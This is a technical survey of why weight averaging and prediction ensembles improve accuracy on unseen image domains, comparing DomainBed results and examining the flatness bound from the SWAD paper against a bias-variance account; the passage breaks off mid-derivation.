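# Flatness or variance reduction: why averaging models helps on unseen domains

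## Averaging methods and the gains to be explained

Model averaging combines M trained neural networks, called members, into one predictor. Weight averaging takes the mean of the members' parameters to produce a single new network. A prediction ensemble runs each member on the input and takes the mean of their outputs. Both methods raise accuracy on kinds of image that the training data did not contain, and researchers explain this gain in two ways.

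Domain generalization means training a classifier on data from several domains and testing it on a domain it has never seen. PACS, a standard dataset for this, holds 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). In one PACS experiment, the photos, paintings and cartoons are the source domains and the sketches are the target domain. A pencil outline of a horse shares almost no colour or texture with a photo of one. The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training on the pooled source images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports ERM accuracy of 97.8% with photos as the target and 79.1% with sketches.

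### The DomainBed benchmark

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced DomainBed, the test suite behind nearly all the results on averaging. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning habits, and some did not explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so readers could not rule out tuning on the test images. The DomainBed study tested nine algorithms with the same procedure, which required training 45,900 networks. Two of DomainBed's seven datasets consist of altered handwritten digits, and the work on averaging reports results on the other five, which contain real images.

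| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo, art, cartoon, sketch |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four older photo collections |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clipart, product, real-world |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | four wildlife-camera locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | six styles, from photos to quick drawings |

Each domain serves once as the target, with the rest as sources. The experimenter sets aside 20% of every source domain for validation, trains a model with each of 20 random hyperparameter settings, and keeps the one that scores best on the pooled validation images. The study is repeated with new random choices, for three runs in total. Training starts from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters, pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The main reported score is averaged over target domains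 and then over datasets, so PACS counts as much as DomainNet, which has nearly sixty times as many images.

When the target domain is unknown, selecting models on source data is the only legitimate option. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried selecting on target images, as an oracle, and accuracy rose by about two points. Their main finding was that, under equal conditions, no specialised algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. By comparison, a gain of two or three points from averaging models, with no change to the training objective, looked large.

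### How each method forms its average

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages weights from a single training run. After a set number of epochs (passes through the data), training continues with a cyclical or high constant learning rate so that the weights keep moving. SWA saves the weights every few epochs during this phase and takes the mean of the saved copies at the end, usually fewer than ten.

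Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, saw two obstacles to using SWA on DomainBed. Training on DomainNet lasted less than two epochs in the original protocol, which leaves hardly any checkpoints to average. On small datasets such as PACS, the network starts to overfit within a few epochs, so a fixed schedule includes overfitted weights in the average. Their method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), therefore averages the weights from every iteration between two points determined by the validation loss. Averaging starts when the loss has stopped falling for three successive readings. It ends when the loss has stayed above a tolerance, 1.2 or 1.3 times its value at the start point, for six successive readings.

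The choice of averaging interval seems to matter more than how often SWAD samples weights within it. On PACS and VLCS together, SWA with a constant learning rate averaged 81.6% and SWAD 83.0%. When Cha and colleagues kept SWAD's start and end points but sampled only every 100 iterations, they got 82.2%. When they sampled at every iteration over a fixed late stretch of training, they got 81.7%, barely above SWA.

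Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble of Averages*, dropped the search for an interval. Their moving average (MA) starts at a step $t_0$ soon after training begins and runs to the end. If $\theta_t$ denotes the weights at step $t$, the averaged weights for $t > t_0$ are

$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}\,\hat\theta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\,\theta_t ,$$

which is simply the running mean of all weights since $t_0$. MA has no patience or tolerance settings to tune. It also changes which network the validation images judge: SWAD reads the validation loss of the network in training, whereas MA measures validation accuracy on the averaged network and keeps the average that scores best.

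Diverse weight averaging (DiWA), from Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combines separate runs. All of them start from the same pretrained network with the same initial classifier layer. They then differ in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, batch order, random image augmentations and number of steps. DiWA takes one set of weights from each run, at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, and averages the sets. It can include every run, or rank the runs by validation accuracy and add each one only if the average does not get worse on the validation images. (Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues published the same year, use a similar greedy rule.)

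A network is a nonlinear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. A shared start keeps the runs compatible, because networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model can often be joined by a straight line in weight space along which the error stays low. Ramé and colleagues found that the average could do worse than its members when the hyperparameter ranges were extreme or the initial classifiers differed.

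A prediction ensemble has no such restriction because it never mixes weights. But at test time it needs M forward passes per image, whereas a weight average needs one.

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of the current weights. It is a useful comparison here because it involves no averaging and directly targets flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights are perturbed.

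### How large the gain is

Cha and colleagues reported a five-dataset average of 66.9% for SWAD against 63.3% for ERM, and highlighted the 3.6-point gap. But the ERM figure is DomainBed's published result, which used only 5,000 training iterations on DomainNet. Cha and colleagues found that too few and used 15,000 for that dataset. When they reran ERM for 15,000 iterations, its DomainNet accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.0% and its five-dataset average came to 64.2%, which reduces SWAD's gain to 2.7 points when the training schedules match.

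DomainNet accounts for about 0.6 of the 0.9 points that SWAD's gain loses when the rerun ERM baseline replaces the published one. The rest comes from higher ERM scores in the reruns on TerraIncognita and OfficeHome, partly offset by a lower one on PACS. On PACS, where SWAD scores 88.1%, using the rerun raises its gain over ERM from 2.6 points to 3.9.

Mismatches like this are easy to make because the reported ERM baseline varies. The July 2020 version of DomainBed gives an ERM average of 63.8% on the five datasets, half a point above the figure Cha and colleagues adopted. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's released code and seeds do not reproduce the published results, because they draw different hyperparameter settings. The safest evidence is a comparison in which one group trained both the baseline and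 the averaged models.

| Runs by | ERM | Single-run averaging | DiWA | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | 64.2 | 66.9 (SWAD) | – | – |
| Arpit and colleagues | 64.0 | 66.5 (MA) | – | 66.8 (M = 6) |
| Ramé and colleagues, random classifier | 64.6 | 66.6 (MA) | 66.8 (M = 20) | 67.1 (M = 20) |
| Ramé and colleagues, linear-probed classifier | 65.6 | 67.1 (MA) | 67.6 (M = 20) | 67.2 (M = 20) |

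The last two rows differ in how the final classifier layer is initialized before the whole network is fine-tuned. It either starts from random numbers or is first trained alone on top of the frozen pretrained network, a step called linear probing. Without averaging, linear probing improves ERM by one point. It also reduces the gains from averaging, from 2.0 points to 1.5 for MA and from 2.5 to 1.6 for the ensemble, but only from 2.2 to 2.0 for DiWA.

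The gaps between averaging methods are much smaller than the gap to ERM. In each of Ramé and colleagues' two rows, the best and worst average accuracies differ by half a point, and the order of the methods changes between rows. The ensemble scores highest when the classifier is initialized randomly, and DiWA does when it is initialized by linear probing. Standard deviations on single datasets reach 0.9 points. On these averages, then, using twenty separate runs improved little on a running mean taken along one run. A few bad runs also hurt DiWA on TerraIncognita, where, with a randomly initialized classifier, averaging all twenty runs gave 48.9% and greedy selection gave 50.5%.

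DiWA's best figure, 68.0% with linear probing, comes from averaging 60 runs and is not quite comparable with the others. Ramé and colleagues pooled runs from three different splits of the source data into training and validation parts, so the members also differ in the images they were trained on. Pooling leaves only one average per target domain, so the figure has no standard deviation.

Arpit and colleagues also reached 68.0%, by ensembling the predictions of the MA networks from each of six runs. MA alone had given 66.5% and the ensemble of ordinary networks 66.8%, so the two gains are partly additive, and an explanation of averaging has to be consistent with that.

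An explanation of the gains also has to cover an effect on model selection. In ordinary training, accuracy on the target domain fluctuates between checkpoints while accuracy on source validation data stays smooth. For the four camera locations of TerraIncognita, Arpit and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two accuracies during a run. It was between 0.03 and 0.30 for the ordinary network and between 0.52 and 0.90 for the moving average. Source accuracy is therefore almost no help in choosing a checkpoint of the ordinary network, but it is fairly informative for the moving average. Some of the headline gain may come from better checkpoint selection alone.

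Averaging helped more in the comparisons that used more pretraining data. Arpit and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network of the same size pretrained on a billion Instagram images, and MA's gain over ERM grew from 2.5 points to 3.9 (67.7% for ERM, 71.6% for MA). With an 81-million-parameter network pretrained on 3.6 billion images, the gain was 5.0 points (70.6% for ERM, 75.6% for MA).

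### Where averaging stands in 2025 and 2026

All the averaging results so far date from 2021 and 2022, but DomainBed and the old baselines are still in use. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, from June 2026, reports results on DomainBed's datasets. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, from February 2026, compares SWAD's 88.1% on PACS with the published 85.5% for ERM, repeating the unmatched comparison of 2021.

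Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful recent test in *High-Rate Mixout*, training the baseline and the averages themselves. With ResNet-50 they got 67.8% for ERM, 68.8% for a prediction ensemble of 18 runs and 69.0% for DiWA, also with 18 runs. Their ERM is three points stronger than that of Ramé and colleagues, and DiWA's gain shrinks to 1.2 points. Most of that gain comes from TerraIncognita, PACS and OfficeHome; on DomainNet, DiWA and ERM are level. With a small vision transformer, the gain was 1.7 points, from 65.4% to 67.1%. On PACS, ERM with ResNet-50 ranges from 84.2% in Cha and colleagues' results to 87.7% here, a wider spread than SWAD's average gain.

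Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose high-rate Mixout, an alternative to averaging over many runs. At each training step, it resets a random 80% of the ResNet's convolutional filters to their pretrained values, so the network cannot drift far from its starting point. A single run scored 69.1%, level with DiWA's eighteen runs given a standard error of half a point, but on the transformer it fell short of DiWA (66.3%). On OfficeHome, adding MA to Mixout raised the ResNet's score by half a point and left the transformer's unchanged.

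The largest recent gains appear with CLIP, a type of network trained on image–caption pairs that can classify images without fine-tuning. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned an open version of CLIP on DomainBed and measured 65.5% for ERM, 72.2% for SWAD and 73.6% for MA. The network scored 71.5% before fine-tuning, so ERM lowered its accuracy by six points, and most of MA's 8.1-point gain over ERM came from avoiding that loss. The best results came from methods that also keep the network close to its pretrained state. MA combined with MIRO, which penalizes changes to the network's internal features, reached 77.7%, and CLIPood, which itself averages fine-tuned weights with the original ones, reached 78.1%.

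Teterwak and colleagues also released a harder successor to the benchmark. They split the target images by how well the pretrained network already matched each image to its label. On the poorly matched images, MA scored 53.0% against 47.0% for ERM, and MA with MIRO reached 57.2%, about the same as CLIPood's 57.1%. As of 2026, averaging is therefore more a component of the strongest methods than the top method on its own, and its margin over the baseline depends heavily on the starting network and on how well the baseline was trained.

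Recent authors still disagree about what explains that margin. Teterwak and colleagues list SWAD and MA under the heading "Flat Optima". *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025), which applies weight averaging to domains that change over time, instead cites DiWA's argument about variance. On the flatness account, averaging moves the weights to a region where perturbing them changes the loss little, and models in such regions lose less accuracy when the domain changes. On the variance account, the averaged models make partly different errors on an unseen domain, and averaging cancels the errors they do not share.

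## What the flatness bound proves

Part of the case for flatness is a theorem that Cha and colleagues published with SWAD. It gives an upper bound on target error that falls as the training loss around the weights gets flatter, and they use it to explain why SWAD works on unseen domains.

### Theorem 1 and its terms

There are $I$ source domains $\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_I$ and a target domain $\mathcal T$. Each source domain supplies $n$ training images, which makes $m=nI$ in all. A single labelling function gives the correct label of every image, whichever domain the image comes from. The loss on one image lies between 0 and 1. For a network with weights $\theta$, let $\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}(\theta)$ be the expected loss on the target domain and $\hat{\mathcal E}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$ the average loss on the training images. The robust empirical loss is the worst training loss within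 a distance $\gamma$ of the weights:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}_{\mathcal D}(\theta+\Delta).$$

The robust loss is far above the ordinary loss in a narrow valley, where a step of length $\gamma$ climbs the walls, and nearly equal to it in a wide, flat one. At a minimum and for small $\gamma$, the difference grows in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). This measure of flatness therefore depends on the most curved direction.

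Theorem 1 holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training images. For every $\theta$ in the parameter space $\Theta$,

$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}(\theta) < \hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal T) + \max_{1\le k\le N}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The divergence $\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal T)$ is twice the largest difference, over all sets of images, between a set's probability in one domain and its probability in the other. The theorem adds half of this divergence, which is 0 when the two domains have the same distribution and 1 when they have no images in common.

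The square root is a confidence term that accounts for the training images being only a sample from the source domains. Here $N=\lceil(\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)/\gamma)^d\rceil$ is the number of small balls that cover the parameter space, $d$ is the number of weights, and $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$ is the greatest distance between two weight vectors. The VC dimension $v_k$ of the networks in ball $k$ is the size of the largest set of images that those networks can label in every possible way.

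### How the proof works

The proof starts with a change of distribution from source to target. The expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 equals $\int_0^1 \mathbb P(\text{loss}>t)\,dt$. For each $t$, the images on which the loss exceeds $t$ form a set, and because the domains share one labelling function, it is the same set in both. The probabilities of that set under source and target differ by at most half the divergence. Integrating over $t$ gives

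$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}(\theta)\le \mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\theta)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D,\mathcal T),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the mixture of all source domains and $\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}$ the expected loss on it. The divergence between the mixture and the target is at most the average over the separate sources, which is the form in the theorem.

Next comes the cover, which brings in the robust loss. Cha and colleagues cover $\Theta$ with $N$ balls of radius $\gamma/2$. Any $\theta$ lies in some ball $k$. Let $\theta_k$ be the point of that ball where the expected source loss is highest. Two points of one ball are at most $\gamma$ apart, so the maximum that defines the robust loss at $\theta$ takes $\theta_k$ into account, and $\hat{\mathcal E}_{\mathcal D}(\theta_k)\le\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$. By the choice of $\theta_k$, also $\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\le\mathcal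 E_{\mathcal D}(\theta_k)$. Subtracting one from the other,

$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\theta)-\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\;\le\;\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\theta_k)-\hat{\mathcal E}_{\mathcal D}(\theta_k).$$

The right-hand side is plain sampling error: the expected loss minus the training loss of one and the same network.

It remains to limit that sampling error in all balls at once. For a single ball, the probability that it exceeds $\epsilon$ anywhere is at most $(em/v_k)^{v_k}e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. The union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances) adds this up over the $N$ balls. Setting the total to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

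$$\epsilon=\max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k[\ln(m/v_k)+1]+\ln(N/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

This expression comes from the appendix of the SWAD paper. It has $2m$ under the root, where the theorem in the main text has $m$, and an extra 1 in the brackets. These differences only change the numbers below, by a factor of about 1.4.

### What Theorem 2 adds

Theorem 1 limits the target error itself. Theorem 2 compares it with the best error that any weights could reach on the target. Let $\hat\theta^{\gamma}$ be the weights that minimize the robust loss, and $\mathcal E^{*}_{\mathcal T}$ the lowest target loss that any weights achieve. Then, except with probability at most $\delta$,

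$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}(\hat\theta^{\gamma})\le\mathcal E^{*}_{\mathcal T}+F+\overline{\mathrm{Div}}+c_1+c_2 .$$

Here $F$ is the lowest robust loss minus the lowest ordinary training loss, $\overline{\mathrm{Div}}$ is the average divergence between the source domains and the target, $c_1$ is the confidence term of Theorem 1 with $2N$ in place of $N$, and $c_2=\sqrt{(v\ln(m/v)+\ln(2/\delta))/m}$, with $v$ the VC dimension of the whole parameter space. The proof applies Theorem 1 to $\hat\theta^{\gamma}$ and then changes distribution a second time, for the weights that are best on the target. That is why the full divergence appears and not half of it. (The printed proof defines those weights by an arg max; the argument needs the arg min.)

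The new term $F$ is the extra loss from requiring flatness. It is zero if the lowest region of the training loss is so wide that moving the weights by $\gamma$ does not increase the loss. However, the theorem applies only to the exact minimizer of the robust loss, which SWAD does not compute. Cha and colleagues call SWAD a heuristic approximation with no guarantee of finding flat minima.

### How large the terms are

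An upper limit on a loss that cannot exceed 1 is informative only if it is below 1. Without the target domain and the validation images, PACS has about 6,000 images for training. Cha and colleagues put ResNet-50 at 23 million weights. Suppose, generously, that the parameter space is only ten times as wide as $\gamma$. Then $\ln N = 23{,}000{,}000\times\ln 10$, or about 53 million, and

$$\sqrt{53{,}000{,}000/6{,}000}\approx 94 .$$

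With the appendix's $2m$, the result is about 66. Both figures leave out the VC dimension, and they are probably too low for another reason. If $\Theta$ is itself a ball, $N$ is the smallest number of balls that its volume allows, but a real cover needs more because its balls overlap.

No realistic amount of data would make the bound informative. With DomainNet's training set of about 390,000 images, the term is still 12, and reducing it to 1 would take 53 million images. A larger $\gamma$ does not help either. With 6,000 images, the term falls to 1 only when $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)/\gamma$ is below 1.0003. At that point the neighbourhood of any weights covers almost the whole parameter space, so the robust loss is close to the worst training loss that any weights can produce.

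The divergence term is also a problem, however many weights the model has. If the source is photos and the target is sketches, the set $A$ of images with black outlines on a white ground contains nearly every sketch and hardly any photos, so half the divergence is close to 1. The bound would then permit an error of 100% even with unlimited training data.

Cha and colleagues concede that the confidence term has a defect when $\gamma$ shrinks to zero. The robust loss then becomes the ordinary training loss, so the confidence term should become the ordinary one too. Instead it grows without limit, because the bound needs more balls as they get smaller. They attribute this to the looseness of the union bound, not to the robust loss, and say that the theory behind SAM has the same defect.

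The defence is correct as far as it goes. Standard VC theory gives

$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\le\hat{\mathcal E}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{v[\ln(m/v)+1]+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with no $\gamma$ in it. The robust loss is never smaller than the ordinary one, so anyone may write $\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}$ on the right and obtain a bound that behaves well near zero. But the substitution only loosens the inequality. Flatness earns a place in the theorem only if the networks within one small ball are so much less varied than those in the whole of $\Theta$ that the drop from $v$ to $v_k$ outweighs $\ln N$. The formula is valid for $v$ up to $m$, and in that range the VC part is never larger than $m$. The most that small balls could save on PACS is therefore about 6,000, at a cost of 53 million. Within that range, the bound without flatness is the tighter of the two for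 every network. (The VC dimension of a ResNet-50 is presumably well above 6,000, in which case the ordinary bound is uninformative as well.)

### From the theorem to averaging

Even if better mathematics removed these excesses and left a bound of the same form with small terms, the bound would still not fully explain why averaging helps. Theorem 1 holds for every $\theta$ at once, including the last checkpoint of ERM, SWAD's average, and random weights. Neither its statement nor its proof involves averaging. Connecting the bound to averaging requires a separate, empirical claim that averaging lowers the robust loss. The robust loss depends on the worst rise in loss around the weights, but Cha and colleagues' flatness measurements track the average rise.

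A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a lower error. Suppose network A has a robust loss of 0.2, network B has 0.3, and the other terms add 0.5. Then A's target error is below 0.7 and B's is below 0.8, but A's error could still be 0.6 and B's 0.1. The robust loss is also the sum of the training loss and the rise in loss around the trained weights, so a network can have a low robust loss because it fits the source images more closely, without being any flatter.

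The bound assumes one labelling function for all domains, which rules out correlation shift, where the relation between image and label changes from source to target. Cha and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and point out that a term for differing labelling functions is easy to add, as earlier theory had done. They are right, but that term would measure how much the labelling functions differ between domains, and flatness would not reduce it.

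Pooling the source domains leaves another gap. The robust loss is the worst value of the loss averaged over all source domains, and this average can be flat where the individual losses are steep. If moving the weights raises the loss on photos by as much as it lowers the loss on cartoons, the pooled loss does not change. *DGSAM* (2025), which proposes a variant of SAM for domain generalization, calls such places "fake flat minima". In its two-dimensional toy problem with two domain losses, one region is flat for both domains and another is flat only in the total, and ordinary gradient descent and SAM both end up in the second. This does not contradict Theorem 1, whose bound is on the pooled loss, but it weakens the intuition that goes with the theorem. If a network is sensitive to small weight changes on each source domain, there is little reason to expect it to be stable on a new one.

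### Flatness and shift as separate terms

Ramé and colleagues object that the bound adds a divergence, which grows with the shift, to a robust loss measured on source data, with no interaction between the two. Lowering the robust loss by 0.01 therefore lowers the bound by 0.01, whether the test images come from the source domains or from very different ones. If flatness worked only this way, it should help as much on familiar domains as on new ones, and the theorem could not explain why averaging does especially well under shift.

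Cha and colleagues read their bound in much the same additive way. They list flatness, domain discrepancy and the confidence term as three separate factors. They say that SWAD works only on flatness and suggest combining it with methods that reduce the discrepancy. One such method is CORAL, which aligns the feature statistics of the source domains. Combining the two raised the five-dataset average from 66.9% for SWAD alone to 67.3%, a small gain in the direction they expected.

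Their results also allow a rough check of the prediction that SWAD helps equally on source and unseen domains. One PACS experiment also kept back a test set from the source domains. SWAD raised accuracy by 1.1 points on that set, from 96.6% to 97.7%, and by 1.8 points on the unseen domains, from 85.3% to 87.1%. The standard error of the second gain is roughly 0.45 points, so the two gains are not clearly different. SWAD also removed a larger share of the errors on source domains, about a third, than on unseen ones, about an eighth. So, at least on this dataset, it is unclear whether SWAD has an extra benefit under shift that the theorem fails to explain.

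The objection is still right about the proof, since Theorem 1 contains no mechanism by which flatness would reduce the effect of a shift. But the absence of a mechanism from one upper bound does not show that none exists, and later theorists have tried to supply one.

### Bounds in which sharpness and shift interact

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, criticize the theory behind SWAD for offering no real analysis of how sharpness affects error under shift. They divide the space of labelled images into $K$ cells. A network is robust with constant $\epsilon$ if, within any cell, its loss on a training image and its loss on any other possible image differ by at most $\epsilon$. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and there are $n$ source and $n$ target examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

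$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal T}\le\hat{\mathcal L}_{\mathcal S}+M\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{n_i^{\mathcal S}}{n}-\frac{n_i^{\mathcal T}}{n}\right|+2\epsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\mathcal T}$ is the expected target loss, $\hat{\mathcal L}_{\mathcal S}$ is the training loss, and $n_i^{\mathcal S}$ and $n_i^{\mathcal T}$ are the numbers of source and target examples in cell $i$. A shift that moves examples only within their cells doesn't change these counts and raises the loss by at most the tolerance $\epsilon$. Only movement between cells counts as divergence. Because cells contain labels as well as images, a change in how the two are related changes the counts, so the bound covers correlation shift as well as covariate shift.

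Sharpness enters through a second theorem, which limits $\epsilon$. Zou and colleagues measure it as $\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the squared length of the trained weights times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Let $r$ be the largest distance, in any cell, between the training example with the highest loss and the nearest point where the loss is lowest. Their result, in slightly rearranged form, is

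$$\epsilon\le\frac{r^2}{2}\left(\Big[n'+O\big(\tfrac{q}{u}\big)\Big]\kappa+\tfrac43 L r\right),$$

where $q$ is the dimension of the inputs, $u$ the number of hidden units, $n'$ an integer no larger than $n$, and $L$ a limit on how fast the curvature of the loss can change across inputs. The product $r^2\kappa$ is what Ramé and colleagues found missing in SWAD's bound. The further an image can move within its cell, the more a low sharpness is worth.

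The second theorem proves the link only for networks with one hidden layer, where the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. It holds with a certain probability over those random weights. Zou and colleagues derive similar relations for ridge regression and two-layer diagonal linear networks, and say that a unified theorem for general networks is still lacking. ResNet-50 is far outside all of these cases.

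The use of cells is also somewhat circular. A photo of a horse and a sketch of a horse can share a cell with a small $\epsilon$ only if the network already has nearly the same loss on both, which is the fact that needs explaining. If they lie in different cells, the divergence term includes the full difference.

The ridge example shows that which solution counts as flatter can depend on the measure of flatness. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\beta\|\theta\|^2/2$ to the squared error, and the Hessian of the penalized loss is $X^\top X/n+\beta I$, where $X$ holds the training inputs. Raising $\beta$ increases this curvature. But it also shrinks the weights, and for large $\beta$ this outweighs the added curvature in the measure $\kappa$, which falls like $1/\beta$, so Zou and colleagues call the solution flatter. Theorem 1 of the SWAD paper measures flatness by how far the loss rises within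 a fixed radius. Applied to the penalized loss, that measure would rank the same solutions in the opposite order.

Zou and colleagues trained on 50 points and then rotated the true weight vector away from the one used in training. Test loss rose less for larger $\beta$. This fits their theory, but small weights keep predictions near zero, which limits the error when the true relation reverses, whatever the geometry of the loss.

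The size of the bound is a problem here too, though a milder one. In a synthetic test with random-feature logistic regression, Zou and colleagues used $n=500$ and $K=1{,}000$, which makes the square-root term alone about $5M$, five times the largest possible loss. They report that their bound is tighter than an older one whose sampling term grows with the size of the model. That is true, but both bounds could still be uninformative. Getting the term below $M$ takes about 12.5 training examples per cell, so the 6,000 training images of PACS would allow about 480 cells to cover all photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. That requirement is demanding, but it doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it is far less hopeless than a term of 94.

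Work on the same-distribution problem has gone further. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, start from a known inequality, which bounds the expected gap between test and training loss by $\sqrt{2R^2\,I(W;S)/n}$. Here $I(W;S)$ is the mutual information between the final weights $W$ and the training set $S$, roughly how much the weights reveal about the particular images used, and $R$ limits the fluctuation of the loss. For ordinary training the mutual information can be infinite, so they analyse a copy of the weights with noise added. Noise hides information about the training set but raises the loss. In flat directions the loss rises very little even with a lot of noise, so flatness allows a lower information term.

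Earlier bounds of this kind used one shape of noise for all training runs. Peng and colleagues let the noise depend on the whole run, including its data and final weights. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their bound was only a few per cent above the measured gap. It also moved in the same direction as the gap when they varied the batch size, whereas an earlier bound had moved the wrong way.

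That result also has weaknesses. Calculating the bound requires gradients and Hessians of the expected loss, which Peng and colleagues estimated on validation data. In the experiments, nearly all of the bound's value came from a penalty term that relies on those gradients, while the product of the information and flatness terms was close to zero. The training and test images also come from the same distribution throughout.

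| Bound | Measure of flatness | Covers domain shift? | Size in a worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, Theorem 1 | worst training loss within $\gamma$ | yes, if the labelling function is shared | confidence term about 94, largest loss 1 |
| Zou and colleagues | $\Vert w\Vert^2$ times Hessian trace | yes, including correlation shift | confidence term about 5 times the largest loss |
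| Peng and colleagues | Hessian, weighted by how final weights vary between runs | no | a few per cent above the measured gap |

None of the three is both informative and applicable to unseen domains. The tight bound could in principle be combined with a theorem about shift, because the change-of-distribution step in Cha and colleagues' proof works with any upper bound on the expected source loss. But that step adds half the divergence between source and target, a term that is again close to 1 for photos and sketches, so even an exact value for the source loss would leave the target error almost unconstrained.

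## The decomposition behind the variance account

The variance account rests on an equation that splits the expected error on the target domain into parts and shows which of them averaging can reduce, whereas the flatness account rests on an upper bound. Ramé and colleagues derived the version of the equation for weight averaging from older results on prediction ensembles.

### Averaging predictions

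Take one target image $x$ with correct label $y$, treated for now as a single number. Training a network involves many random choices, such as the sample of training images, the batch order and the hyperparameters. Ramé and colleagues collect all of them in a learning procedure $l$, which produces weights $\theta(l)$ and a prediction $f(x,\theta(l))$, or $f$ for short. Let $\bar f$ be the mean prediction over all learning procedures. The error of one network is then $y-f=(y-\bar f)+(\bar f-f)$. Squaring this and averaging over procedures removes the cross term, because $\bar f-f$ averages to zero, and leaves

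$$\mathbb E\,(y-f)^2=\underbrace{(y-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

If the model from every training run labels a certain sketch of a dog as a horse, the error is bias. If only some of the models label it correctly, part of the error is variance.

Now let $M$ members predict, and take the mean of their predictions. If all members come from the same distribution of procedures, the mean has the same expected value as a single prediction, so the bias stays as it was. The variance of a mean of $M$ quantities is $1/M^2$ times the sum of their $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances. This gives the formula that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996:

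$$\mathbb E\Big(y-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f_m\Big)^2=\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}.$$

The covariance, $\text{cov}=\mathbb E[(f_m-\bar f)(f_{m'}-\bar f)]$, measures how much two different members deviate from the mean together. If the members always agree, the covariance equals the variance and the ensemble is no better than one network. If they deviate independently, the covariance is zero and only $1/M$ of the variance remains.

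Subtracting the ensemble's error from the error of a single member gives the gain:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{M-1}{M}\,(\text{var}-\text{cov}).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance never exceeds the variance, so the gain cannot be negative.

A related identity, which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) trace to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, holds without taking expectations. For any fixed set of members, the squared error of the mean prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from that mean. For identically distributed members, the expected value of this distance is exactly the gain above. Unlabelled target images are therefore enough to measure the gain in squared error. Because disagreement among members matches this gain by arithmetic, an experiment that finds the match does not thereby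 support the variance account.

### From predictions to weights

Weight averaging needs one more step. Let $\theta_{\rm WA}$ be the mean of the members' weights and $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\theta_{\rm WA}$ the displacement of member $m$ from it. For small displacements,

$$f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\theta_{\rm WA})+\nabla f(x,\theta_{\rm WA})^\top\Delta_m+O(\|\Delta_m\|^2).$$

Averaging over the members cancels the linear terms, because displacements from a mean add up to zero. The weight average and the prediction ensemble therefore differ only by a term of order $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance of any member from $\theta_{\rm WA}$. This is Lemma 1 of the DiWA paper, and the same holds for the difference between their losses. Combined with the formula of Ueda and Nakano, it gives the four-term result for the expected target error:

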